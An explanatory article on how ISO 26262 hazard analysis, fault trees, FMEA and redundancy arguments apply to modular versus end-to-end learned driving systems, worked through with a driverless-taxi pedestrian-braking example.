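# Machine learning in safety-critical systems: bounded components or end-to-end control, and what each does to hazard analysis

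## Hazard analysis and the ways to build a learned driving system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls or a factory robot arm. Engineers make such systems safe largely through analysis. They divide the system into functions and the functions into smaller parts, give each part a stated task, and work out what happens when a part fails at it. This method is hard to apply to machine learning because a trained model gets its behaviour from data, and nobody writes that behaviour down in advance.

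An engineer who wants to use learning in a car has to decide how much of the driving system should be learned. A neural network can do one job inside a system that people designed, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. Or it can drive the car, turning images into steering commands with no designed parts in between. The choice also matters to the assessor who must judge whether the finished car is safe enough for the road, because the familiar methods of judging depend on the machine having parts.

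### How car makers analyse hazards

The main safety standard for electronics and software in cars is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011. Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for things the system could do that would hurt someone. The standard defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of ..." (quoted in Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). The item is the system under study, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. The word "malfunctioning" makes the definition narrower than the ordinary meaning of "hazard". A driver who trusts automated steering so much that he stops watching the road is in danger even if the steering works as designed, and Salay and colleagues wanted a wider definition for that reason.

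For each hazard, engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent the hazard or keep it tolerable. If an emergency-braking system could brake hard on an empty motorway, the safety goal is that it must not. Engineers also give the hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), which sets how rigorous the work on it has to be. A rating of QM, for "quality management", means that ordinary good practice is enough. The safety goal and every requirement derived from it inherit the hazard's rating. At ASIL C, for example, the standard highly recommends that software degrade gracefully, dropping to a reduced but safe mode after an error. At ASIL D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, a second and separate way of doing the same job.

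ISO 26262 attaches requirements to components. A component is a part of the system that has its own function and that a team can build and test separately. An interface is the agreed form of whatever passes between two components, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. The architecture consists of the components and their interactions, arranged in levels.

Engineers usually draw the process as a V. Going down the left arm, they set the safety requirements for the software, design an architecture to meet them, assign each component its share, and write the smallest components, called units, at the bottom. Going up the right arm, they test each unit against its own design, then the joined units against the architecture, and finally the assembled software against the safety requirements. If the work is in order, an assessor can trace any unit back to the hazard it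 helps to control. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the standard, of which 41 apply to the architecture and 34 to units.

### A pipeline of separate modules

The classical self-driving car fits the V with little adjustment. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as a sequence of modules with carefully specified interfaces. Perception turns sensor data into objects, drivable areas, positions and velocities. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a trajectory, and control converts it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, started out roughly this way. It relied on many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo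 says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

A modular pipeline can therefore contain many trained models. Each one is a learned component, meaning it has one stated function and engineers have decided its inputs and outputs.

Modular systems are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Teams can improve their own sub-tasks without waiting for each other, and after a malfunction they can find the module where the error began, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out. But the interfaces between modules lose information. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, so the planner never receives the other details of the scene. Errors also pass from one module to the next. If perception misreads a traffic light, a planner that works perfectly will still plan the wrong action.

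### One network from camera to steering

A monolithic end-to-end system has no such modules. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle in 1989, but the example safety engineers argued about came from the chip company NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to turn each picture from one front-facing camera directly into a steering command.

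The team began by recording human drivers, with three cameras behind the windscreen filming the road while the car logged the steering. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. They expressed each steering command as 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, because 1/*r* is zero when the car drives straight, whereas *r* would be infinite. Left and right turns have opposite signs. The team kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in lane. The network output a value of 1/*r* for each image, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the mean squared difference between that value and the correct one.

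Good human drivers rarely drift out of position, so their data contain few examples of how to recover. A network trained only on those data would let the car drift slowly off the road. The team added images shifted and rotated as if the car were off course, and paired each with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds. They never told the network what a lane marking, a guard rail or another car is.

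The network was tiny by present standards, with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also covered ten miles of a divided highway with no intervention. In their simulator, the team assumed that each human takeover lasts six seconds. If that held on the road, 98% would mean a takeover about every five minutes. The experiment showed that a network whose only output is steering can learn to follow a lane, which is much less than driving requires.

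More important for hazard analysis, Bojarski and colleagues reported that end-to-end training allows no clean break between feature extraction and control. They had meant the convolutional layers to extract features from the image and the last layers to act as the controller. When they displayed the activity of the early layers, the outline of an unpaved road was plainly visible, so the network was doing something like road detection. No engineer had specified this, and an engineer who wanted to write a requirement for "the lane detector" would have found no part to write it for.

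### Modules that learn together

The modular end-to-end system lies between these two, keeping distinct modules but training them jointly. The standard example is UniAD, a research system that Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). A later survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), treats UniAD as a conceptual turning point because its designers organised detection, mapping and prediction around the final plan.

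UniAD first merges the images from several cameras into a single bird's-eye view of the scene. One module tracks other road users in that view, and another marks lanes, dividers and crossings. A motion module then forecasts several possible paths for each road user, and an occupancy module forecasts which patches of ground will be occupied. The planner produces a series of waypoints for the car and moves them away from those patches.

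On a diagram, UniAD looks much like the classical pipeline, but its modules exchange queries, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. A classical pipeline would instead pass a list of objects in a format that an engineer chose. UniAD's modules still produce intermediate outputs that a person can read, such as tracked vehicles and a lane map. Hu and colleagues trained the tracking and mapping modules for six passes through the data, then trained everything together for twenty more. In that second stage, an error in the planned path can change the weights of the modules that detect cars.

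The modules seem to help. When the team trained a planner with none of the intermediate tasks, its planned paths led to a collision 0.77% of the time on average, compared with 0.43% with all five modules in place. These figures come from recorded drives, though. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD had only an open-loop evaluation, in which the car's choices have no effect on what happens next. A plan can do well on such a test and still go wrong once other drivers react to it.

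### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

UniAD and the NVIDIA network are both called "end-to-end", which causes a lot of confusion. The term can describe a training method that uses the error at the output to correct every part of the system, including the part that reads the sensors. It can also describe an architecture in which a single network does everything. *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls the single network the "narrow" sense of the term and classifies UniAD as "modular end-to-end". *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the broad sense, which includes any fully differentiable program from sensors to plan, even if it isn't one black box. In a differentiable program, training can trace an output error back to each weight.

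Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo makes the same point in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Even careful writers use "end-to-end" in both senses. Nebot and Berrio Perez define an end-to-end model as one without specialised modules, but illustrate it with a diagram of interconnected modules that learn jointly.

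An assessor who hears that a car is "end-to-end" therefore learns something about how it was trained, but not whether anything inside it can be inspected.

### The 2017 recommendation

Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo examined ISO 26262 for places where a trained model would need different treatment from ordinary software. They found five, including the level of the system at which machine learning is used. They recommend that the standard "only allow the use of ML at the component level".

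The reason Salay and colleagues give is that an end-to-end approach challenges an assumption behind the standard, that engineers can model a complex system as a "stable hierarchical decomposition of components each with their own function". Hierarchical means the division goes level by level, as in the V model. A component has its own function if somebody can write a requirement for it. Stable means the division stays the same from one version to the next, and they doubted that any structure that emerges in training would do so. Without such a decomposition, they concluded, most system safety techniques are of limited use.

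The body of the paper is milder than its conclusion. It recommends, in effect, that ISO 26262 "not encourage" end-to-end learning. That is some way short of a ban, especially in a standard that grades many of its methods from "highly recommended" down to no recommendation for or against.

The three researchers' example of end-to-end learning was the NVIDIA steering network, and they described the approach as using learning to implement a whole software system, including its architecture. For component-level use, they assumed that conventional code would connect units containing trained models. UniAD came six years later and fits neither description well. Its components have stated functions, as the recommendation asks, but the connections between them are learned.

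The industry has moved towards large, jointly trained models. In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network from camera to actuation. The London company Wayve also trains one model for the whole driving task. *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (Leggett, 2026) reports that its cars began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026, under supervision for now. *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz plans to put the system into production cars within two years, as driver assistance rather than autonomy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company has gone from many small models to a few large ones that it trains jointly,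 but that it keeps readable outputs between them and has a separate layer check every trajectory. Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since a higher standard is harder for its newer rivals to meet.

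## Tracing a hazard from the vehicle down to its components

A driverless taxi in a city might fail to brake when a pedestrian steps into the road. An engineer working to ISO 26262 would rate the risk of that event, write a safety goal to prevent it, and then divide the goal among the parts of the car. The failure rates in this example are illustrative.

### Rating the hazard

Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes how three ratings combine into an ASIL. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (situations that almost never arise) to E4 (very frequent ones). Controllability measures whether an ordinary driver could still avoid the harm, from C0 (generally possible) to C3 (difficult or impossible). The engineer adds the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B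 and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, gives QM.

A car can kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. A city taxi drives among pedestrians on almost every trip, which makes the exposure E4. With nobody at the wheel, controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D.

The missing driver accounts for much of that. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) analysed SMIRK, an emergency-braking system they built for a simulator, which uses a trained network to recognise pedestrians. They judged a missed pedestrian to be highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. If that means C1, the total falls to 8 and the same event is only ASIL B. They judged controllability to be very low for ghost braking, where the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

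A hazard's rating also depends on where the vehicle operates. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) analysed driverless delivery vans that receive their paths from sensors and computers in a depot. For each function, they asked what would happen if it stopped working, did too much, did too little or worked only intermittently. They identified eight causes of a collision with a pedestrian, from failed brakes to a faulty prediction. Below 10 mph, in a depot that keeps people away from the vans, none of their six safety goals rose above ASIL A. Between 10 and 25 mph, with people free to walk about, three reached ASIL C.

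Their rating of only ASIL B for the vans' own obstacle detection and brakes in the fast case looks doubtful. They justified it by saying that on-board emergency braking provides some controllability, but emergency braking can't help if the obstacle detection or the brakes have failed. The standard also counts only what the driver or other road users can do as controllability, according to *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how BMW analysed its first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

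### From the safety goal to the parts

The safety goal for the taxi could be that the car shall not collide with a pedestrian in its path. A car that never moved would meet that goal, and one that braked at every shadow would come close, so the engineer also needs a goal against unnecessary hard braking. SMIRK's designers state both goals in one sentence, which requires the system to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

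The first goal depends on four functions. Detection must report every pedestrian on or beside the road within 50 metres and locate each one to within 50 centimetres. Prediction must flag each reported pedestrian who could be in the car's path within the next four seconds. Planning must command braking early enough for the car to stop before it reaches anyone flagged, and the brakes must slow the car as commanded. All four requirements inherit ASIL D. The detection requirement is realistic in form. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) has a similar one, for identifying pedestrians at a crossing when the car is 50 metres away, and SMIRK has the same 50-centimetre tolerance.

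The engineer can now check whether the parts together meet the goal. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second. If detection, prediction and planning take one second between them and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², it travels 14 metres before braking starts and another 14 while braking. It stops within 28 metres, well inside the 50 metres. On ice the brakes might slow the car at only 1.5 m/s². Braking alone would then take 64 metres, and the car would hit the pedestrian even though no component had failed.

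So the requirements hold only under certain assumptions about the world. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a standard formula for this:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

Given the assumptions about the environment (*D*), a machine that meets its specification (*S*) must satisfy the requirement (*R*). One study applied this to a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional braking controller, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. In some cases, the car failed to brake for small children, for people crossing from left to right, or in bad weather. The study attributed the failures in extreme fog to a gap in *D*, which a team can close by excluding fog from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Failures to detect children require a better detector, because an operational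 design domain that includes city streets can't exclude children.

Mistakes made at this stage carry through to all later stages. Pandey and colleagues require a van to stop if it loses contact with the depot for more than three seconds, because they calculate that a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its sensors. The correct distance is 20 metres. Readers can find the error because the reason is recorded next to the requirement, and allowing such checks is much of the purpose of tracing requirements.

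### Building the fault tree

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that can each produce the event above it alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together to produce it.

Suppose the team tolerates 10⁻⁸ failures to brake per hour, or one in a hundred million hours. Suppose too that the car meets a pedestrian it must brake for once every ten hours, which is 0.1 encounters an hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number of failures it can allow per encounter:

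10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

Werling and colleagues use a longer version of this calculation. They multiply how often a situation arises by the probability that the system fails in it, the probability that a collision follows, and the probability that the collision causes an injury. In one of their examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, a failure always leads to a crash, and one crash in ten is fatal. If they allow 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour from this situation, the system may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters. That limit equals 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, the same as the taxi's. The taxi's limit per encounter is lower only because it meets its situation five times as often.

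The team then splits the 10⁻⁷ among the four functions. Detection gets the largest share because it has the hardest job.

- The car does not brake for a pedestrian: 10 × 10⁻⁸ (OR gate)
  - Detection fails: 4 × 10⁻⁸ (AND gate)
    - The camera channel misses the pedestrian: 10⁻⁴
    - The lidar channel misses the pedestrian: 10⁻⁴
  - Prediction fails: 2 × 10⁻⁸
  - Planning fails: 2 × 10⁻⁸
  - The brakes fail: 2 × 10⁻⁸

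Detection has two channels, one using a camera and one using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each misses one pedestrian in 10,000, far too many for either to be used alone. But if either channel can trigger braking, detection fails only when both miss the same pedestrian. If the channels are independent, that happens with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, a quarter of the budget.

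Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that also defeats the other channel, such as low sun and spray together. These shared failures would occur in 10⁻⁶ of encounters (1% of 10⁻⁴), about 25 times the detection budget. The car would then fail to brake about eleven times as often as the team tolerates, even if the other three functions stayed within their budgets. To keep detection within its budget of 4 × 10⁻⁸, no more than about 0.03% of a channel's failures could have a shared cause.

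At an OR gate, the probability that at least one of several failures occurs can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, however the failures are connected. A hidden connection makes the estimate too low only at an AND gate, where the tree multiplies probabilities.

The team can't easily test for the connection either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...*, derive how much testing is needed to support a small failure probability. After *N* encounters without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below roughly 3/*N*. The team therefore needs about 30,000 failure-free encounters, or 300,000 hours of driving, to support each channel's failure probability of 10⁻⁴. To show directly that the channels fail together no more than 4 times in 10⁸ encounters, it would need 75 million failure-free encounters,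 the same number as if it tested detection as a black box and ignored the two channels. The reduction in testing comes entirely from assuming that the channels fail independently, so the team has to support that assumption another way, by studying what makes them fail.

### What the 10⁻⁸ refers to

ISO 26262 sets a target of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour for ASIL D, which engineers usually write as 10 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours. The target covers only random hardware failures, such as a logic gate that sticks at one value. Engineers can estimate how often parts fail in this way and add up the rates.

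Schildbach explains that software errors are systematic. They come from wrong requirements or coding bugs, and a bug produces the same error whenever the same conditions recur. The standard therefore sets no comparable failure rate for software and relies on rigour in development. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states the underlying premise that enough rigour reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

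A learned detector's mistakes are neither clearly systematic nor clearly random. The same image normally produces the same mistake, which makes the mistake systematic, but over thousands of different encounters the misses look random, and a team can estimate their rate. For this reason, Werling and colleagues treat the misses as random variables and compare their method to the fault tree analysis that ISO 26262 prescribes for hardware. They found little help in the existing standards. ISO 21448, the companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, suggests breaking a risk target for the whole vehicle into performance targets for components, but they consider it vague about how to do this.

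Using 10⁻⁸ for the taxi's learned behaviour is therefore an assumption that the standard doesn't justify. BMW's framework bases its target on human drivers instead. The system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, by a set margin, in each of three categories: light, severe and fatal. With the paper's made-up accident figures, human drivers cause severe or fatal injuries 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. Human driving seems a better starting point for setting a learned driver's target, although someone still has to choose the margin and divide the total allowed rate among the hazards.

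### Working upwards with FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The engineer takes one component, lists the ways it can fail, and traces the effects of each failure up to the vehicle. The table shows this analysis for the camera channel of the taxi's detection function, using the prompts Pandey and colleagues used for the depot vans.

| Failure of the camera channel | What prediction receives | Effect on the car | Possible safeguard |
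|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: it misses a pedestrian | Nothing | No braking | Let lidar trigger braking alone |
| Too much: it reports a pedestrian who isn't there | A false object | Sudden braking, and perhaps a rear-end collision | Require lidar to agree |
| Too little: it reports the pedestrian late or in the wrong place | A short warning or a wrong path | Late braking or none | Widen the safety margins |
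| Intermittent: the pedestrian flickers in and out | A broken track with no reliable speed | Late braking | Carry the track across short gaps |

The safeguards in the first two rows conflict. If either channel can trigger braking, a false alarm in one will stop the car, but if both have to agree, a miss in one leaves the pedestrian unprotected. The fault tree didn't show this conflict because its top event was a failure to brake, and ghost braking is a different top event that needs its own tree.

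Werling and colleagues resolve the same conflict with a third channel. In their example, radar, camera and lidar each check for obstacles, and the car makes an emergency stop when at least two of the three detect one, so a single miss or false alarm does no harm. They also show that testing each sensor separately requires fewer encounters. If the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, the probability that the vote fails is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the complete system as a black box would take around 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

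FMEA carries over well to learned components. Salay and colleagues noted in 2017 that these components can have their own kinds of faults, for example in the training set or the learning algorithm. But those faults all appear as a wrong output for some input, which is also how ordinary software mostly fails. The engineer can therefore fill in the FMEA table without knowing what happens inside the network, as long as the component has an output to observe.

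Both methods assume that something fails. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also looks for unsafe commands in a system whose parts all work as designed.

### Lower ratings for redundant parts

Developing a component to ASIL D is expensive, and two channels double the work. ISO 26262 can reduce that work through ASIL decomposition, which lets a team replace one requirement with two redundant ones at lower ratings. For example, one ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B. According to Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, each new requirement must achieve the safety goal by itself, and the parts that implement them must be sufficiently independent. If the parts aren't independent enough, both requirements keep the original rating.

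The taxi's channels fail the first of these conditions. A channel that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 doesn't come close to 4 × 10⁻⁸ on its own. Werling and colleagues had the same problem with their sensor channels and concluded that each had to keep the full rating, even though the redundancy does protect the car from a bug in any one of them. They regard this as a limitation of the standard. Two imperfect sensors can meet the target together in the fault tree, but each must still be developed as rigorously as if it worked alone.

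Engineers judge independence through a dependent failure analysis. They look for common causes, where one event disables several parts, and for cascades, where the failure of one part makes another fail. In conventional electronics, typical causes are shared resources such as a power supply or memory. Sari and Reuss also look for performance shortcomings, where two parts perform poorly in the same situation even though neither has broken.

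Driving has many potential common-cause failures. Werling and colleagues report that both radar and lidar software sometimes has trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object. A slippery road can make steering ineffective, along with the braking meant to keep the vehicle safe if steering fails. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds calibration errors, which shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally, and software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it.

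Having separate teams write the software may not help much either, since earlier research found that independent versions of a program are likely to contain the same errors, as Schildbach points out. Gottschalk and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained networks on the same image-classification task and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even among the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, where zero would mean no correlation. If two channels each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *ρ*, both fail with this probability:

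*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With the taxi's 10⁻⁴ and a correlation of 0.60, this comes to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The second channel would then prevent fewer than half of the first one's misses. That figure is pessimistic for a car, because the networks were run on small academic image sets and the taxi has two different kinds of sensor. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave networks different simulated sensors, the correlation fell further, but not enough to reduce testing by as much as independent errors would allow. They could also train the networks to make uncorrelated errors, but the individual networks then performed worse.

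The same problem exists within a single channel. SMIRK's requirements let the detector miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If misses were independent from one image to the next, it would miss a pedestrian in five consecutive images less than twice in a million. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) explains why they often aren't independent. Rain may disturb each image separately, but if the cause of a miss is the way another car's paintwork reflects light, it will still be there in the next image.

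BMW's framework addresses this partly by training the channels on separate datasets and partly by measuring each sensor's performance separately for each situation. For the final estimate, Werling and colleagues switch from fault trees to Bayesian networks, diagrams of probabilities that can represent a shared influence such as a wet road. Fault trees represent shared causes poorly, and they also treat every event as either a success or a failure. Detecting a pedestrian half a second late is neither, since late braking still reduces the speed of impact.

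At Siemens, Zeller built fault trees, component by component, for a small rover with a learned pedestrian detector, and reported the results in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (2023). The trees were useful for finding combinations of failures that nobody had guarded against, but he had no method yet for assigning probabilities to the detector's weaknesses.

### Contracts between the parts

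Checking each part separately is enough only if the parts fit together. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this condition explicit by giving each part a contract. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) defines a contract as a set of assumptions and a guarantee. A part satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumptions do.

In the taxi, detection's reports are guaranteed on the assumption that the pedestrian is in view and there is no thick fog. Prediction relies on receiving a report of every pedestrian within 50 metres. Planning relies on receiving every flag from prediction and on brakes that can deliver 7 m/s² of deceleration, which requires a road with enough grip. If the weather and the road are as assumed, each part's guarantee supplies what the next one needs, and engineers can conclude, without analysing the whole car at once,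 that it will stop.

McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, turned to contracts after failing to write a single safety argument for a self-navigating ferry. The argument needed too many steps with too many connections, and not all the companies involved wanted to share their details. With contracts, McGeorge and Glomsrud could concentrate on the new navigation software and rely on the positioning system's existing record.

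Analysts check whether each contract's guarantee could fail even when all its assumptions hold. They also check the links between components, which are easy to overlook, because one component could meet its guarantee and still leave the next one's assumption false. For example, SMIRK's designers deliberately limited its requirements to upright pedestrians, excluding people sitting or lying on the road. If the taxi's team bought such a detector but designed its prediction component to rely on detections of everyone, both components could meet their contracts and the car could still run over someone who had fallen.

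Contracts can also include probabilities. *The missing link*, by Salay and colleagues, starts with a limit on crashes caused by misperception, assumes that every other component works as designed, and divides the limit among hazards as a "risk budget". For each hazard, it multiplies how often the situation arises, how often the component misperceives it dangerously, and how often a crash follows. It also reserves part of the budget for unlisted hazards. To illustrate how large that part might be, it cites a catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes, leaving 0.6%. However, those crashes involved human drivers, and a learned driver may crash in new ways.

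### What the method needs from the decomposition

The analysis relies on four properties of the way engineers have divided the car.

Tracing a hazard this way requires boundaries between components. A limit of 4 × 10⁻⁸ on detection failures is meaningful only if the car has an output that counts as its detections, which an engineer can record and compare with what was on the street. The engineer also needs this output to fill in the second column of the FMEA.

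Tracing a hazard to a component also requires a specification of that component, because without one nobody can tell whether a given output is a failure. Learned components are already hard to specify. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely, but in 2017 Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for pedestrian recognition. People learn such categories partly from examples, and a training set is an incomplete substitute for a definition. Salay and colleagues thought a partial specification would still be useful. An engineer can require the component to identify pedestrians, trace that requirement to the hazard, and add checks, such as rejecting any detected pedestrian more than nine feet tall.

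Multiplying failure probabilities in a fault tree assumes that the failures are independent. To justify this, the engineer must identify two separate mechanisms and argue that they fail for different reasons, which is difficult even for a camera and a lidar.

The last property is stability between versions. Manufacturers retrain learned components often, and a safety analysis takes too long to restart each time. In *The missing link*, the structure of the argument depends on the task, not the network that performs it, so after retraining the team mainly has to recheck the error rates at the bottom of the argument. For the taxi, the team would keep the tree and the contracts and measure how often the new camera network misses people. It would also have to recheck the failures the two channels share, because the new network may have started to miss the same people as the lidar.

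## Checking which steps survive when one network does the whole task

Suppose the taxi's team replaces detection, prediction and planning with one network that turns camera images and lidar measurements into steering, throttle and brake commands. The brakes are still ordinary hardware. The team still has to show that the taxi will stop for a pedestrian, so it repeats the analysis from the beginning.

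### The steps that carry over

The hazard and its ratings are the same however the software works, so the hazard is still ASIL D and both safety goals still apply. The limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter also applies, because the team calculated it from the tolerated risk and the number of encounters, without reference to any component.

The assumptions about the environment carry over too. An engineer can use the taxi's braking distance to set a requirement for the whole network. On a dry road at 50 km/h, the network must command full braking while the car is still at least 14 metres from the pedestrian.

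The team can test this without looking inside the network. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 unit-level techniques in ISO 26262 and found that most of those that suited trained models without modification were black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs. Examples are boundary-value analysis, which for the taxi might mean placing a pedestrian right at the edge of the required range, and error guessing, in which testers try the situations they expect to go wrong. Some tests that alter the network also work, such as cutting its connections or changing its weights at random to see how well it tolerates faults. About 40% of the unit-level techniques don't apply to trained models at all, whether the model is a small component or does the whole task.

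### The steps that fail

The team can no longer allocate the safety goal to separate components. The new network may well compute something like the list of pedestrians that the detection component produced, but it doesn't output that list, so nobody can measure whether the list is complete. The whole network inherits ASIL D because it has no redundant parts to divide the rating between.

Component FMEA fails for the same reason. The only output left to analyse is the command to the car, and applying the usual failure-mode prompts to it yields the hazards the team started with: no braking, unnecessary braking, late braking and intermittent braking.

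The fault tree shrinks to this:

- The car does not brake for a pedestrian: 10 × 10⁻⁸ (OR gate)
  - The network does not command braking: 8 × 10⁻⁸
  - The brakes fail: 2 × 10⁻⁸

Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025) observe in *HySAFE-AI* that an end-to-end component would typically appear in a fault tree as a single node. In the taxi's tree, the network is now a basic event, meaning one that the tree doesn't break down further.

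Losing the modular tree adds less to the testing burden than it seems to. The team needs about 37.5 million encounters without a failure to support 8 × 10⁻⁸ directly. In the modular tree, prediction and planning were each limited to 2 × 10⁻⁸, and testing either one to that figure would take 150 million encounters, because an OR gate makes each part's target stricter. It was the AND gate that reduced the testing needed, and it relied on the two detection channels failing independently.

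That independence argument no longer holds. The taxi still carries a camera and a lidar, but one network combines their data, so the sensors no longer provide two separate ways to trigger the brakes. The team could cover the camera and check that the car still stops without a picture, but that test wouldn't show what the network does when the camera image seems to show an empty road and the lidar data show a person.

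Failures also become harder to investigate. Engineers can no longer look for the module where the error began, because the recording contains only the sensor data and the wrong command.

### The 2017 argument, premise by premise

Salay and colleagues begin their case against end-to-end learning by claiming that the unit "no longer exists". By a unit they mean a distinct component that a team can develop independently of the architecture. Units let a human assessor understand a complex system piece by piece, and they let engineers combine proofs about the pieces into a proof about the whole. A neural network has layers, but these don't count as units because they only execute a function that training supplies. The claim is true of a monolithic network almost by definition, but only partly true of UniAD, whose modules are trained jointly.

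The argument's next premise is that any structure found inside the network is a product of training. Salay and colleagues grant that it might be possible to extract parts with distinct functions from a trained network, and Bojarski and colleagues had come close when they saw the outline of a road in their network's early layers. This premise is also true, but it doesn't by itself show that the structure can't be analysed. Civil engineers routinely analyse soil that nobody designed, and they can do so because the soil remains in place when the bridge is built.

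The remaining premise is that if engineers retrain the network on slightly different data, "this structure can change arbitrarily". Training adjusts the weights in small steps and stops at a point where further small steps don't help. A large network has many such points, so training can end at a different one even if the data haven't changed. Networks at two such points can have very different structures and still behave similarly. The premise about retraining is the only one that depends on evidence, and Salay and colleagues offered no experiment to support it.

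A single learned component can have the same problem if it grows too complex. In the extreme case, that component is the whole architecture. ISO 26262 guards against this by limiting component size and requiring each component to do one coherent job, but these rules are hard to apply to a network because nobody can judge its complexity by reading it.

This helps explain why the taxi's old pedestrian detector was acceptable. Engineers specified its inputs and outputs, and their analysis of the car never relied on anything in between. The detector is also a network with no designed units inside, and its internals may be just as unstable, so the objection is to how much of the car's behaviour depends on one learned part.

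### Three limits of the traditional methods

Pitale and colleagues at Nvidia reach a similar conclusion by examining the analysis methods. They argue from first principles, without an experiment, that FMEA and fault trees are unsuited to large trained models in three ways.

Both methods assume discrete failure states, such as a stuck valve. Inside a trained network, quantities are continuous and spread over many numbers, and failures are statistical deviations. Late detections cause the same difficulty in a modular car. Engineers can still define a discrete failure at the network's output, such as the taxi not commanding full braking 14 metres before the pedestrian.

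The methods also assume that engineers can trace causes to effects. Every output of a network follows from its input by arithmetic, and researchers can switch off part of the network and see what changes. Pitale and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that no clear causal chains exist in a model where millions of parameters interact. But engineers do lack a short chain of named events, such as "detection missed the pedestrian, so planning did not brake". This limit weakens the taxi's analysis most, because a fault tree consists of such chains.

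Finally, traditional analysis assumes that behaviour is stable over time, but a trained model's behaviour shifts with its context. The taxi might brake for a pedestrian after one sequence of images but not for the same pedestrian after another. Ordinary software with memory can also do this, but its engineers can usually list the states that matter.

Pitale and colleagues adapt the old methods, FMEA and fault trees, to the network's internal blocks. This works only if the analyst can see how the model is built.

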